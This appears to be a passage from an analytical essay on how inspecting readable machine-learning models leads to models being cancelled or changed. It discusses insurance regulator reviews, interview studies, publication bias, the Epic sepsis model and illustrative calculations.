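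Nobody seems to have counted how many variables insurers have dropped after a review. NAIC's staff examine models when a state asks them to, and NAIC keeps a database for confidential communication between regulators. Each state decides for itself whether to accept a model or a particular variable. According to NAIC's *Model Review Manual* (2025), the staff don't recommend a decision or write the objections that go to insurers.

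A researcher could still try to make a count. Some filings are public, as the Maryland case showed, so the researcher might be able to see which variables regulators questioned and whether insurers then withdrew them. The count would mostly cover faults visible in a single variable. NAIC's staff don't test whether a model has a worse effect on a protected group, so their reviews could easily miss weak proxies that together disadvantage that group.

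### What people say when researchers ask

Interviews with people who build models could reveal changes that never appear in public documents. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) draws on interviews with about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations about how they used explanations of machine-learning models. About a third worked at non-profits such as universities and think tanks, and the rest at companies. In a separate group of interviews, data scientists who did not yet use such tools described what they hoped to do with them.

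The interviewers asked whether an organisation used explanations, which types it had used, and how it decided when to use them. The answers show what people do with explanations, but not how often reading a model stops its use. To measure that, researchers would have to ask something like how many of a person's last ten models changed because someone objected to a rule, weight or curve. Explanations are also a broader category than inspection, because many are post-hoc.

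Some organisations in the study asked to remain anonymous or to be left out of the acknowledgements. Promising confidentiality probably helps researchers get honest answers, but it also prevents others from checking individual accounts. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer said changes made to satisfy regulators were common, but not all of them would have come from reading the model.

### Which cases become public

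The published cases could make inspection look rarer or more common than it is. Confidentiality hides some cases, as it does with audits of hiring tools, and a company that finds an embarrassing weight has good reason to delete it quietly. Faults that developers find early are the least likely to become public, because they haven't harmed any customers or applicants.

A few of these stories, however, get more publicity than other failures. A model that gives higher scores to people called Jared is memorable, whereas one that misses its accuracy target rarely makes headlines. People who favour readable models also have a reason to repeat the memorable stories.

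Summaries can then add cases that don't belong by leaving out some of the reasons. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 factors for their 61 systems, or about 2.4 each. Anyone who gave only one reason per system would leave out 86 of them and would probably keep the most striking. Johnson and colleagues' short description of the Amazon case, for example, mentions the bias but omits the poor recommendations.

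The effect of publicity on a count can be written as a formula. Let the odds be the number of cancellations due to inspection divided by the number of all other cancellations. Then

published odds = true odds × (chance that an inspection case becomes public / chance that another case does)

Johnson and colleagues' collection has 2 inspection cases and 22 others, if both state algorithms count, so the published odds are 2/22. The true share depends on which kind of case is more likely to become public:

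| Chance that an inspection case becomes public | True share of cancellations due to inspection |
|---|---|
| Three times that of other cases | 3% |
| The same as other cases | 8% |
| A third of that of other cases | 21% |

There is no good evidence about which row is closest to the truth. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few organisations explained publicly why they had abandoned an algorithm. They suspect that some had other reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts. If so, the public reasons are also unreliable for the cases we know about.

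### Counting changed models as well

All these percentages leave out models that organisations changed and kept. A fault that someone finds by reading a model is usually easy to repair, so the organisation is more likely to change the model than to cancel it.

Outcome testing can also lead to a model being changed, even when the model is of a readable type. Johnson and colleagues' collection includes a widely used sepsis model from the hospital software company Epic. It was a linear model, so anyone with its weights could have read it, but Epic kept it secret. From 2021, outside studies showed that its AUC was lower than reported and that it raised many false alarms. Those findings led Epic to replace it with a version that used different inputs and predicted a different outcome, and to advise hospitals to train the new version on their own records. A study of cancelled systems alone would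 leave out this case because the model was replaced.

An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose that a group of companies builds 1,000 models in a year, cancels 50 and changes 400 others:

| | All cases | Due to inspection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Changed | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Cancelled or changed | 450 | 163 | 36% |

Inspection accounts for more than a third of all cases when changes are counted along with cancellations, but it seems hardly to matter when only cancellations are counted.

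Suppose that newspapers report ten of the 50 cancellations, including two of the three due to inspection. In another of the ten, a bad weight was one of several problems, but later writers give it as the only reason. Readers would then attribute 3 of the 10 cancellations to inspection, or 30%, which is five times the true share. The 30% figure is close to the 36% for all cases only by coincidence, since the newspapers reported none of the 160 changes.

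The result depends heavily on the 160, the number outsiders are least able to observe. If only 20 of the 400 changes came from inspection, the combined share would fall from 36% to 5%. If 300 did, it would rise to 67%. A company that logged each edit and its reason, as GAM Changer allows, could work out its own figure. It would still have to decide whether deleting a coefficient with the wrong sign counts the same as removing a rule that could have killed someone.
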